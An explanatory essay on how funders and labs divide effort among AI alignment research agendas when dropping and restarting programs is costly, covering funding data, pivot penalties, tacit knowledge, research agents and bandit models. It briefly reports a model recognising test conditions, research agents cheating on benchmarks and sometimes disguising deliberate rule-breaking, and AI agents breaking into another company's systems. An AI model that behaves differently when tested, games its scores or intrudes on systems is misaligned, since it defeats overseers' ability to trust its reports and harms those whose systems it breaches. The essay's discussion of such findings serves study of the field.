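# Dividing effort among rival AI alignment research agendas when dropping one is costly

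## What are the rival agendas, and who divides effort among them?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what people want and to keep very capable systems from pursuing harmful ends of their own. According to *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), the phrase first appeared around 2016 in work on future machines far more capable than people, and academics and companies later applied it to existing systems too. Nobody has a method that works reliably, and the field is divided among a number of research agendas, or programs. Each is a line of work with its own assumptions, methods and people, which a group pursues over years towards one goal. Funders, AI companies, governments and the researchers themselves have to decide how much effort each agenda gets. These decisions are hard to reverse, because a program that loses its support also loses people, skills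 and tools, which anyone who wants it back later has to rebuild. That is a reason not to move everything to whichever agenda looks best this year.

### Five agendas and what they assume

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing by examining its internals, whereas most other methods judge a network by its outputs. In the best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, researchers break networks into pieces using tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that split a model's internal activity into many rarely active parts. They assume that people can understand the pieces and that a dangerous goal would be visible among them.

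Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people could not check unaided. One of its main proposals is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. The agenda assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing it, and debate also assumes that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one.

Work on theoretical foundations, much of it called agent foundations, uses mathematics to describe an idealized reasoner or goal-seeker before anyone builds one. Its researchers assume that results about agents in general will hold for whatever kind of machine is eventually built.

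Model evaluation means testing trained models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for bad conduct, such as deceiving an overseer. It assumes that a model's behavior in tests is a fair guide to its behavior in use.

In automated alignment research, AI systems do the alignment work while people direct and review it. This approach depends on models becoming good enough to help before they become too dangerous to rely on, and on reviewers being able to tell sound alignment research from research that only looks sound.

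There is already evidence about some of these assumptions. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a July 2026 dataset of 323 events in the field's history, describes an Anthropic tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool indicated that the model recognized it was being tested in 16 to 26% of benchmark transcripts, and in under 1% of real traffic. This doesn't prove that the model behaved differently when tested, but a model that can recognize tests could do so, which weakens the case for relying on evaluations alone. The finding came from interpretability research, so a funder who had dropped that research to pay for more evaluations would have had a harder time discovering this problem with them. Automated research similarly depends on oversight, because somebody has to check what the automated researchers produce.

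### In what sense they are rivals

Even if the agendas help each other, they are rivals, mostly because they need the same resources. A researcher who spends a year on debate cannot spend it on interpretability, and an experiment on a large model uses computing power that another team wanted.

People may be the scarcest of these supplies. In May 2026, *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026) praised researchers who had taken risks on ambitious safety work that did not succeed. Buck Shlegeris replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall, because of what the people who went into it could have done instead. His view is not neutral, since he works at Redwood Research, which is known for AI control (safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its users) and recruits from the same pool. Still, a popular agenda can do harm without producing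 any bad results if it draws talented people away from more useful work.

Jha and colleagues describe a deeper kind of rivalry, in which work that counts as progress on one idea of alignment counts as a setback on another. They separate three ideas:

- Task Reliability: a system is aligned if it does what its developers and users want it to do.
- Social Judiciousness: a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people actually use it, create or worsen bad social trends.
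- Takeover Avoidance: a system is misaligned if it steers the world towards undesirable outcomes. The fear is of a capable system that hides its aims until people can no longer interfere.

Their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. A research program that reduces it makes models more reliable and less likely to spread misinformation, so it scores well on the first two ideas. Someone worried about AI takeover may still object, because the program makes models more competent without making their aims safer. Similarly, training a model to show no objectionable reasoning improves its visible output but may teach it to hide its intent.

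Jha and colleagues concede part of the objection that such conflicts are rare and that most safety work helps on every count. Filtering dangerous material out of training data serves more than one of the ideas with little loss of useful abilities, and outside evaluation of models can serve all three. But they argue that the conflict returns even in evaluation when somebody has to choose the tests. An audit for demographic bias and an audit for the ability to self-replicate are different pieces of work, and an official who wanted one may get the other. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave it to future experiments to find out how often reducing hallucinations also raises the abilities a scheming model would need, so the size of the conflict is unknown. Even so, a funder has to decide what an agenda is supposed to prevent before judging which agenda is best.

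### Who decides

Philanthropic funders built most of the field. The largest, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), gave about $304.5 million by its own annual totals, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $144 million. Smaller grantmakers sometimes deliberately concentrate their grants. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes one such policy, which limits technical grants to work ambitious enough that it might still apply to strongly superintelligent systems.

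In the same dataset, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute accounts for about $159 million and ARIA, a UK research agency, for $74 million. Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union have added smaller sums.

AI companies allocate their own staff and computing power, and a single team can shift a large part of an agenda. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems that bear more directly on safety. No outside funder had to approve the change. Companies also influence outside researchers through grants. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service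 to support safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. Suggested topics include safeguards that survive later retraining and how models learn to game their rewards. Research on theoretical foundations does not need such credits, so this kind of grant favours experimental agendas whatever the company thinks of theory.

Researchers also divide effort when they choose a job or a project. Braun complains that job and funding incentives pull them away from ambitious problems. If that is right, the overall division depends partly on what looks safe on a job or grant application, and differs from the one the same researchers would choose for the field as a whole.

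### How effort divides today

*A genealogy of AI safety* lists $763.6 million in grants between 2005 and mid-2026. About $326 million of that (43%) went to field-building, which covers fellowships, regranting funds and some large government programs. Evaluations received about $96.7 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. Interpretability received about $1 million, or roughly 0.14% of the total.

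The last figure is too low to reflect the amount of work on interpretability, which is one of the busiest parts of the field. The dataset's search for papers on the subject found 69 for 2021 and 657 for 2025. Most of the money for interpretability probably never takes the form of a grant labeled "interpretability". Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay their own interpretability researchers, and grant tables don't include company payrolls. Investors put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company, but the dataset keeps such investments in a separate column because investors expect their money back. A further $83.6 million in grants has no assigned agenda, mostly because donors described it only as technical safety work.

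The dataset's headings also distort how funding appears to be divided among agendas. It lists all of Canada's $36.5 million and Australia's $19.7 million under evaluations, but puts money for the British institute's original taskforce under field-building. Equally reasonable headings would move tens of millions of dollars from one agenda to another. Other public records cannot fill the largest gap, which is company payrolls. Manifund's *Trace*, for example, is a database that gathers AI safety grants from public sources, so it leaves out payrolls too.

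Fellowships, which pair newcomers with experienced mentors, show where the next researchers are being trained. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects and mentor streams publicly listed by four fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and tagged each with its research themes. Garg treats each project as a bet, and the collection as a picture of what the field is betting on. Unlike grant tables, the collection includes mentors who work at AI companies.

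Counts of this kind lack a clear unit. SPAR (2026) lists 137 projects for its spring round, and the first, a Berkeley project on detecting deception and power-seeking from a model's internal signals, is tagged as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. Totals by theme therefore add up to more than the number of projects. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* describes a single stream whose mentors work on scalable oversight, AI control, interpretability, robustness and security, and more narrowly on automated AI research and evaluation infrastructure. That stream could be counted as one agenda or seven. A theme may also be popular with newcomers because it is easy to start on, so its popularity is weak evidence of how many senior people work on it.

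Public headcounts can't settle how effort is divided among the agendas. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes a contractor's attempt, over several weeks, to list every AI safety organization for MATS, with its staff and spending, almost entirely from public information. One funder was named in senior positions at four organizations, so a careless count would include that person four times. Contractors, including the writer, weren't listed at all. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative manages expenses for 26 research groups, some of which have nothing to do with AI, and Non-Trivial, a program for young researchers, devotes an estimated 10 to 25% of its effort to AI risk. Safe Superintelligence, a company with $3 billion raised and perhaps 50 employees, had published only a 217-word manifesto and a link for job applicants. Public sources don't show which agenda those employees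 are working on, or whether that agenda is on anyone's list.

A funder who wants to back agendas that others neglect has poor data to work from. The available records show that governments moved into evaluations in 2024 and 2025, but they aren't good enough to show whether interpretability or any other agenda is short of money.

### How the money changed in 2026

Until recently, little money went to AI safety. Austin Chen, who runs the funding platform Manifund, estimated in its *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) that the world spent 100 to 1,000 times as much on AI (hundreds of billions of dollars a year) as on AI safety (hundreds of millions).

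In September 2026 Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projected that wealth from AI would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Berger said the figure came from a model and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic has since listed. The $40 billion is for all causes, and nobody has promised AI safety a specific share. But a fiftieth of it would be $800 million a year, more than the total of all the grants that *A genealogy of AI safety* lists over two decades.

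More money probably wouldn't remove the need to choose between agendas, because money was not always what the field lacked. Favaloro, a grantmaker for technical safety at Open Philanthropy before it changed its name, wrote that a shortage of grantmaking staff had held back its funding, and that a search for missed opportunities had turned up surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. That was before the new wealth, and the number of trained people has grown since. Still, the number of experienced researchers can't multiply within a year, as funding can. As funding grows, agendas may compete less for grants and more for people who can lead a team.

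The new money also has a common source. Stan gives the example of Redwood Research, which is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If donations like this come to depend on the share prices of AI companies, independent scrutiny of those companies will depend on them too.

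*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), which poses questions for a safety strategy meeting in October 2026, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and how much safety funding would go with it. One commenter passed on an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and would have guessed higher. That estimate is a hunch, too weak to rely on. It is easier to establish that safety funding is exposed to the AI companies' fortunes, because the donors Chen names include employees of those companies, the OpenAI Foundation, and two long-standing individual funders whom Chen suspects of being heavily invested in AI.

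The field has already been through a smaller crash. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, pledged about $160 million at its launch in 2022. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces $18.7 million in named AI safety grants made before the exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to give money back. A crash in 2027 or 2028 would hit programs that had hired because of the boom, and would force funders to drop some of those programs at a time the funders did not choose.

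A commenter on Chen's questions suggests that this may be less bad than it sounds, because a crash would probably mean that self-improving AI is further off, making safety funding less valuable. That argument works for urgent work but is less reassuring for an agenda that needs ten years, because there would be enough time to finish it but nobody left to work on it.

### The decision

All of these parties, from a foundation to a single researcher, face a problem of the same shape. In each period, which might be a grant round or a company's planning cycle, the decision-maker has a limited budget $B$ of money, staff time or computing power, and divides it among $n$ agendas. Agenda $i$ gets $x_i$, and the amounts cannot add up to more than $B$:

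$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n \le B$$

Each agenda $i$ would do an unknown amount of good per unit of effort, $\theta_i$. The decision-maker has only an estimate of each $\theta_i$, and the agenda with the highest current estimate is the favourite.

People learn how promising an agenda is mainly by working on it. Arguments and track records help a little, and one funder can learn from programs that another pays for, but if nobody pursues an agenda, people learn almost nothing more about its promise.

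Whoever moves effort from one agenda to another bears closing costs on the old one, such as the loss of a trained team, and setup costs on the new one, such as recruiting and building tools. The switching cost is the sum of the two. If the funder is reopening an agenda it closed earlier, the setup cost is called a restart cost.

There may also be a deadline $T$, after which alignment research comes too late for the systems it was supposed to make safe. An early deadline leaves little time for the benefits of a rebuilt team, or of anything learned from a trial, to make up for the resources spent. Nobody knows $T$, and it may be related to the budget $B$. If Chen's commenter is right, a crash that shrank $B$ would also delay $T$.

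## What does it cost to drop a research program and restart it?

When a funder closes a research program, it loses a trained team. The team's half-finished experiments also lose most of their value, because nobody else knows them well enough to write them up. The funder may also break commitments, for instance to fellows who moved to another country for the job. People remember broken commitments, which makes hiring harder for the funder's other programs too.

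Setup costs include training new staff, collecting data and building tools. Building trust can take longer than any of these, and a team that wants to test unreleased models can't begin until a company trusts it enough to give it access. Restarting a program costs less than setting it up from scratch to the extent that its staff, data, tools and trust survived the closure.

Suppose a team loses a year of output when it changes agendas, and the new agenda is 20% more productive than the old one. The team then needs five years on the new agenda to make up the loss. If the deadline is three years away, the team should keep its old agenda, even though the new one is better.

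### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is money or effort that nobody can get back. It is the same whether a program continues or closes, so it should not affect the decision. People confuse sunk costs with switching costs because the same spending often creates both.

Suppose a foundation has put $10 million into each of two programs. The first has an experienced team and tools that work. The second lost its senior researchers last year, and its tools run only on models that nobody uses any more. The $10 million already spent is not a good reason to keep either program. But closing the first would break up a team that might take $2 million and eighteen months to rebuild, while closing the second would lose almost nothing. The foundation should therefore consider how much money and time it would take to rebuild what each program has now.

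Even the $2 million doesn't count in full, because the foundation will pay it only if it later wants the program back. If the chance of that is one in four, the expected cost is $500,000, plus a quarter of the harm from an eighteen-month delay. The foundation also has to avoid counting the team's experience twice. An experienced team gets more done per dollar, and the estimate of how much good the program will do if it continues already includes that benefit. Adding the lost productivity again as a harm of closing the program would make continuing it look better than it is.

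### What researchers lose by changing direction

A funder that moves existing researchers to a new agenda keeps the people but loses some of the benefit of their expertise. Hill and colleagues measured this loss in a 2025 *Nature* study. They scored each paper by how far the journals it cited differed from those its authors had cited before, and scored patents in a similar way. The further researchers moved from their past work, the less impact their new work had, which they call the "pivot penalty". They also found a penalty when an outside shock, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, had drawn researchers into a new area, so the whole effect is less likely to come from weaker researchers changing topics more often.

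*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee's report on an earlier version, praises the data but raises other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. It also questions the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance. Impact in this literature mostly means citations, which is a further problem for an alignment funder. The first people to enter a neglected agenda may get few citations because few others work on it, even though they may be doing exactly what the funder wants.

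Lost expertise is probably only part of the explanation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programs are less likely to get in if they change discipline, even though they have little expertise and few contacts to lose. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the target discipline appears to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage, so part of the barrier seems to be a lack of trust, which an insider can remedy fairly easily. The evidence on the letters is only suggestive, however. Admissions committees may also have had good reason for caution, because applicants who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

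Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated the monetary cost of changing research direction. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside money for medical research on a particular topic and invites applications. Myers scored how similar each topic was to scientists' earlier publications, giving most weight to shared subjects that are rare elsewhere. He then estimated how the decision to apply depended on this similarity, the money on offer and the expected number of competitors.

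The 2018 version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a fairly small change. In the online appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The possible next projects, spaced one standard deviation apart, are all still in virology: a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine, a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, and a method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

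Money attracts applicants, but much less than familiarity does. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity has an effect roughly 100 times larger than being at the 80th percentile. Some of the reluctance to switch topics comes from equipment, since a single piece of biomedical equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. The rest comes from specialized knowledge, habits of thought and scientists' own preferences.

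The fourfold figure measures how much money it takes to get scientists to move, not how much research is lost when they do. It may also overstate the money needed for an ordinary change of topic. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so the topics may be ones that scientists had been avoiding, though pressure from Congress may bias the figure downward. Even an expensive switch can be worth making, since Myers found that targeted calls seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

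### Who leaves when the money stops

Researchers who change topic but stay in science at least remain available. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied those who leave. The standard NIH research grant, the R01, usually lasts four to five years, after which a lab can apply to renew it. Even when the NIH agrees, the money sometimes arrives late. The study covered only renewed grants, and more than a fifth of them had a funding gap of over 30 days. Tham and colleagues used university spending data and tax records to compare staff in labs with a gap to staff in similar labs without one, before and after the old grant ran out.

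In labs that had only one R01, a funding gap raised the chance that a staff member would no longer be working in the United States by 3 percentage points, an increase of about 40%. The effect lasted for at least five years. About half of these people seem to have left the country permanently, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. The increase was largest for graduate students and postdocs, at 6.1 points, while faculty showed no effect on employment. Staff who kept working in the country after a gap earned 20% less than their peers.

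Three points is a small share of a team, so a short gap usually won't destroy a lab. But this study counts someone who takes a job at another American lab as employed, even though that person has left the old program. One lab head described a technician who had found another job by the time the grant money came through. All of these programs also got their funding back. Staff have much more reason to leave if a funder drops a program for good, so it makes sense to treat these figures as a lower bound on the damage.

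Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that much of the loss happens early and that a funder that changes its mind after three months may be too late to prevent it. Labs with several R01s showed no effect on jobs or earnings. A second source of money was apparently enough to protect their staff, and many small alignment organizations don't have one.

### What written records preserve

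When people leave a research program, they take knowledge with them that documentation may not preserve. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi tested whether documentation can replace that knowledge in a 1995 article on nuclear weapons design, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Physics Today's *learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions of explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols, so they can store and copy it, and it can survive in a library for centuries. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is what nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. It disappears when the last person who has it retires without teaching anyone.

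Their first evidence comes from Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. By early 1943 its physicists had worked out the idea of the bomb in some detail, and several thought the rest would be easy. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director, had written in 1942 that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. One early plan was to buy a gun from the military and use it to fire one piece of nuclear material into another. No existing gun was suitable, so the laboratory had to design most of the gun itself.

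Countries that started their atomic bomb programs later had much better documents to work from but did not save much time. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American bomb. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. The British program is better evidence. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, and Britain still took longer than the Americans had. Rehiring a few members of an old team may not restore everything the whole team could do.

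MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. By then the laboratories had written much of their understanding into computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers insisted that the programs did not replace human judgment, though experts have some interest in saying this about themselves. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States, and the number was shrinking.

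MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that recovering a lost skill is not necessarily easier than acquiring it the first time. But they add that a second attempt starts with some idea of how hard the task is, that related industries can keep part of the skill alive, and that there may be a simpler way to make something crude that works.

A later American case comes with a price. Fogbank is a secret material used in the W76 nuclear warhead, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had closed the plant that made it. When the agency needed Fogbank again, problems in making it cost $69 million and, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), helped delay the first refurbished warhead by a year. In answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published, the NNSA acknowledged that many of the experienced staff had retired, and the GAO's view was that the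 agency had kept few records. (The molten-salt reactor, a design that American researchers dropped in the 1970s, lost its experts in much the same way.)

A commentary from the same Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blames bad management rather than a lack of expertise. This explanation has some merit, because the NNSA had a plan for dealing with the risk and failed to carry it out. The $69 million cost is therefore partly due to a badly run restart. The agency eventually succeeded, and says the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old.

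### How much of this applies to alignment

None of these studies covers alignment researchers. Costs are probably lower in their field, partly because most of these researchers have not had time to become very specialized. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Someone with that much experience should be faster to replace than a weapons designer with twenty years.

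Alignment teams also own little specialized equipment. Their main tools are code, which costs almost nothing to store, and computer chips, which work as well for one agenda as for another. Some tools do become outdated during a pause. For example, a sparse autoencoder trained on a particular model is of little use once researchers have moved on to newer models. But a program that had kept running would have had to train a new one anyway, so stopping adds only slightly to the expense.

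The difficulty of switching also depends on how a program ends. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction, it moved together, and its members could still use much of what they knew about models and about working with each other. That is much less disruptive than closing a nonprofit and hoping to rehire its staff. People who often change agendas may also get better at it, although nobody seems to have measured this.

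The findings about people probably carry over to alignment better than the findings about equipment. Many newcomers to alignment work on short fellowships or one-year grants, so they resemble the postdocs in Tham and colleagues' data more than the professors. They can also earn a great deal elsewhere, and an AI company may hire them within weeks. The doctoral admissions study is also relevant, since a fellowship mentor can vouch for a newcomer, and a funder who closes an agenda's fellowship loses that source of trust.

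Alignment researchers also have tacit knowledge. An interpretability researcher learns from dozens of dead ends which striking results are usually artifacts, and papers rarely report those dead ends. Theoretical work may be the easiest to lose. It has almost no tools to preserve, and when only a handful of people understand why a line of argument looked promising, most of the program's knowledge may be lost if it closes. I guess that restarting would take months for an experimental agenda with public code and years for a theoretical one, but no study yet supports either estimate.

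### Do AI research agents make switching cheap?

AI agents could make it much easier to drop and restart research programs, because a lab can assign a hundred copies to a new agenda in an afternoon, and they won't have left for other jobs when the lab wants to restart an old one. The best direct evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of being truthful) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

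For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and checked its scores on several benchmarks. They repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

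The 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not see results and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, not counting chips, and one researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200.

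The agents began each attempt in a fresh session and knew about earlier attempts only from a memory file, a shared literature survey and other agents' posts. The team was in effect restarting from written records after every experiment, and its scores kept rising. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a test on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29.4% when they had it. There was only one run per condition, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that good records can give agents some of what people gain from experience.

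Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, looked at agents that have to divide effort among rival research plans. Their system stores each plan as a document, separately from the work of the agent that carries it out. An untested plan can therefore wait while the agents try something else. The system chooses which branch of plans to pursue at random, but favours branches with better results so far. If $Q$ is a branch's average score, the chance of choosing it is proportional to $Q^{\alpha}$, where

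$$\alpha = \min\left(\frac{1}{r},\ 10\right)$$

and $r$ is the fraction of the budget that remains. Take two branches that have scored 0.6 and 0.5. At the start $\alpha$ is 1, and the system picks the better branch 55% of the time. With a fifth of the budget left $\alpha$ is 5, and the figure rises to 71%. With a tenth left it is 86%. The system explores while there is still time to use what it learns, and concentrates later. It pays for planning and for experiments, but nothing extra for leaving one branch and taking up another.

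Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, which keeps improving a single line of work. On 12 tasks that asked agents to rediscover established findings in AI research, PrimeScientist scored 10.3% higher on average and made 50.6% fewer attempts. Much of the higher score comes from one task. Without it, PrimeScientist averaged 0.753 and AutoResearch 0.727. Each system also ran only one search per task. In repeated searches on six separate code-optimization tasks, the two systems scored almost exactly the same, and PrimeScientist needed about 24% fewer attempts. The evidence that PrimeScientist needs fewer attempts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gets better results.

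Together, these experiments suggest that agents can do much of the work of a restart. They can survey the old literature, write the code and reproduce earlier results, which would otherwise take a new team months. If that cut the setup time in the earlier example from a year to three months, an agenda that was 20% better would make up for the lost time after another fifteen months, so switching would become the right choice with three years to go.

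But people still did a lot of the work. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures and checked the benchmarks carefully before any agent started. The choice of benchmarks mattered, because agents that optimized for only one found methods that did not generalize. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference, but the researchers did need to decide what would count as success. Researchers starting a new agenda without good benchmarks have to build them first, so some of the setup work moves from training staff to designing tests.

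Judging the results is harder still when there is no score. Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to research that is difficult to supervise, such as scalable oversight. Models are not yet good substitutes for expert reviewers either. On TASTE, a 2026 test of choosing between safety proposals, the best model agreed with experts less often than humans were estimated to. Monitors also caught agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these the agent reran the same model to get a better score by chance, but in some it disguised a deliberate plan to break the rules. Without benchmarks and fixed rules, a reviewer would find cheating harder to detect.

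Using AI agents to do research more cheaply doesn't lower the price of computing power. Thirty minutes on one chip is enough to study sycophancy in a small model, but some dangerous behavior may appear only when a large model works on its own for days, and each experiment on that would be long and expensive. PrimeScientist's budget counts the text its agents read and write but not chip time, so a lab can't use its savings to estimate how much hardware a new agenda would need. An outside team would also have to persuade a company to give it access.

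Some evidence suggests that the method works on larger models. In an early test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered the same ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the result is not evidence about failures that nobody has learned to measure.

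For now, agents help most with agendas that have measurable goals. Work on reducing sycophancy is already close to the point where a lab could pause it and restart it within a week, provided the lab keeps the benchmarks and records. Agents can help with theory or scalable oversight too, but as long as only a few people can tell whether the work is any good, losing those people will set it back nearly as much as before. Funders therefore have a reason to spend money on keeping those people together, and to worry less about pausing programs that agents can restart. They may be tempted to do the opposite, because the programs that are easiest to restart will also show the most progress per dollar.

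## When do bandit models say to switch?

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options of unknown worth, where people learn about an option only by trying it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. A gambler with a row of machines must decide whether to keep playing the one that has paid best so far or spend money learning about the others. A funder choosing among research agendas faces a similar problem, with a year's work on an agenda in place of each pull.

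Research planning was one of the first uses of bandit models. Niño-Mora's *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (2023) traces the models to Thompson, who studied how to divide people between two treatments while learning which was better. John Gittins, who found the best-known solution to the bandit problem, came to it through planning pharmaceutical research, according to Glazebrook and Minty's *A Generalized Gittins Index for a Class of Multiarmed Bandits* (2009).

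### The Gittins index

Gittins and Jones published their solution in 1974 for a version of the problem in which the decision-maker works on one option per period, with no end date. Work on one option reveals nothing about another, and an option doesn't change while nobody is working on it. A payoff next period is worth $\beta$ times the same payoff now, where $\beta$ is below 1. In alignment, $\beta$ could represent the risk of running out of time. If there is a 10% chance each year that the deadline arrives, a payoff next year is worth 0.9 times the same payoff this year.

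Under these conditions it is possible to score each option from that option's own prospects, and always choosing the highest score is optimal. The score, called the Gittins index, is the best average payoff per period that the option offers to someone who can quit at any time:

$$G = \max_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta^t r_t\right]}{E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \beta^t\right]}$$

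Here $r_t$ is the payoff in period $t$, $E$ is the expected value, and $\tau$ is the quitting time under some rule, such as "work for a year and quit if there are no results".

In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) explain the idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. Their example is Pandora's box, a search problem from the economist Martin Weitzman. Someone has a box worth 10 and can open two others for 1 each, but may keep only one box. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. If there were time to open only one, the first would be the better choice, with an expected total of 11 after the fee, compared with 10.6 for the second.

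A box's index is the guaranteed prize at which opening the box stops being worthwhile. The index is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second. When there is time to open both, opening the second box first is slightly better, with an expected total of 11.4 instead of 11.3. It can therefore be better to try a long shot first, because the safer options will still be there if it fails.

The same reasoning applies to two research agendas. Agenda A yields a known 1 a year. Agenda B yields 2 a year with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and one year of work reveals which. With $\beta = 0.9$, a payoff of 1 a year forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ today, so A is worth 10 and a successful B is worth 20. Someone who tries B and finds that it yields nothing loses a year and then goes back to A, which is worth 9 from today's point of view. Trying B is therefore worth

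$$20p + 9(1-p) = 9 + 11p$$

This is more than 10 if $p$ is above 1/11, or about 0.09. The best rule for B is to quit after a year if it yields nothing, which makes its index $20p/(1+9p)$. This exceeds A's index of 1 at the same threshold. At $p = 0.2$, B's index is 1.43. B would yield only 0.4 on average in its first year, but trying it is still right because we can continue if it succeeds and lose only a year if it doesn't.

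*On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (Weber, 1992) gives an intuitive proof that this rule is optimal. In the proof, a landlord charges researchers a fee for each year of work on an agenda. The landlord sets the highest fee at which starting is still worthwhile, and this fee equals the Gittins index. If the results are disappointing, the landlord lowers the fee just enough to keep the researcher from quitting, and never raises it again. Nobody can expect to make a profit, so the expected payoff from any plan is at most the expected fees.

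A researcher who always works on the agenda with the highest current fee pays the largest fees first. Early payments count for more, so no other plan pays more in total. This researcher also breaks even, because they never leave an agenda while it is going better than its fee implies. Their payoff therefore equals the largest possible total of fees, and no plan can beat that.

The proof works only if switching is free. Paying the largest fees first may mean switching between agendas many times, and if each switch has a cost, the total can easily exceed the benefit of the better order.

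### What a switching cost changes

Now suppose that each switch between A and B costs 1, which is a year of A's output. Someone working on A who tries B pays 1 immediately. If B fails, returning to A costs another 1 a year later, which is 0.9 today. Trying B is now worth

$$-1 + 20p + (1-p)(9 - 0.9) = 7.1 + 11.9p$$

Switching to B is better than staying with A only if $p$ is above 0.24. At $p = 0.2$, switching is worth 9.48, compared with 10 for staying. B still has the higher Gittins index, 1.43 to 1, so a funder who followed the index would wrongly switch.

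For someone already working on B who doesn't yet know whether it will succeed, leaving now is worth 9 after subtracting the switching cost of 1. Staying is worth $8.1 + 11.9p$, so staying is better unless $p$ is below 0.08.

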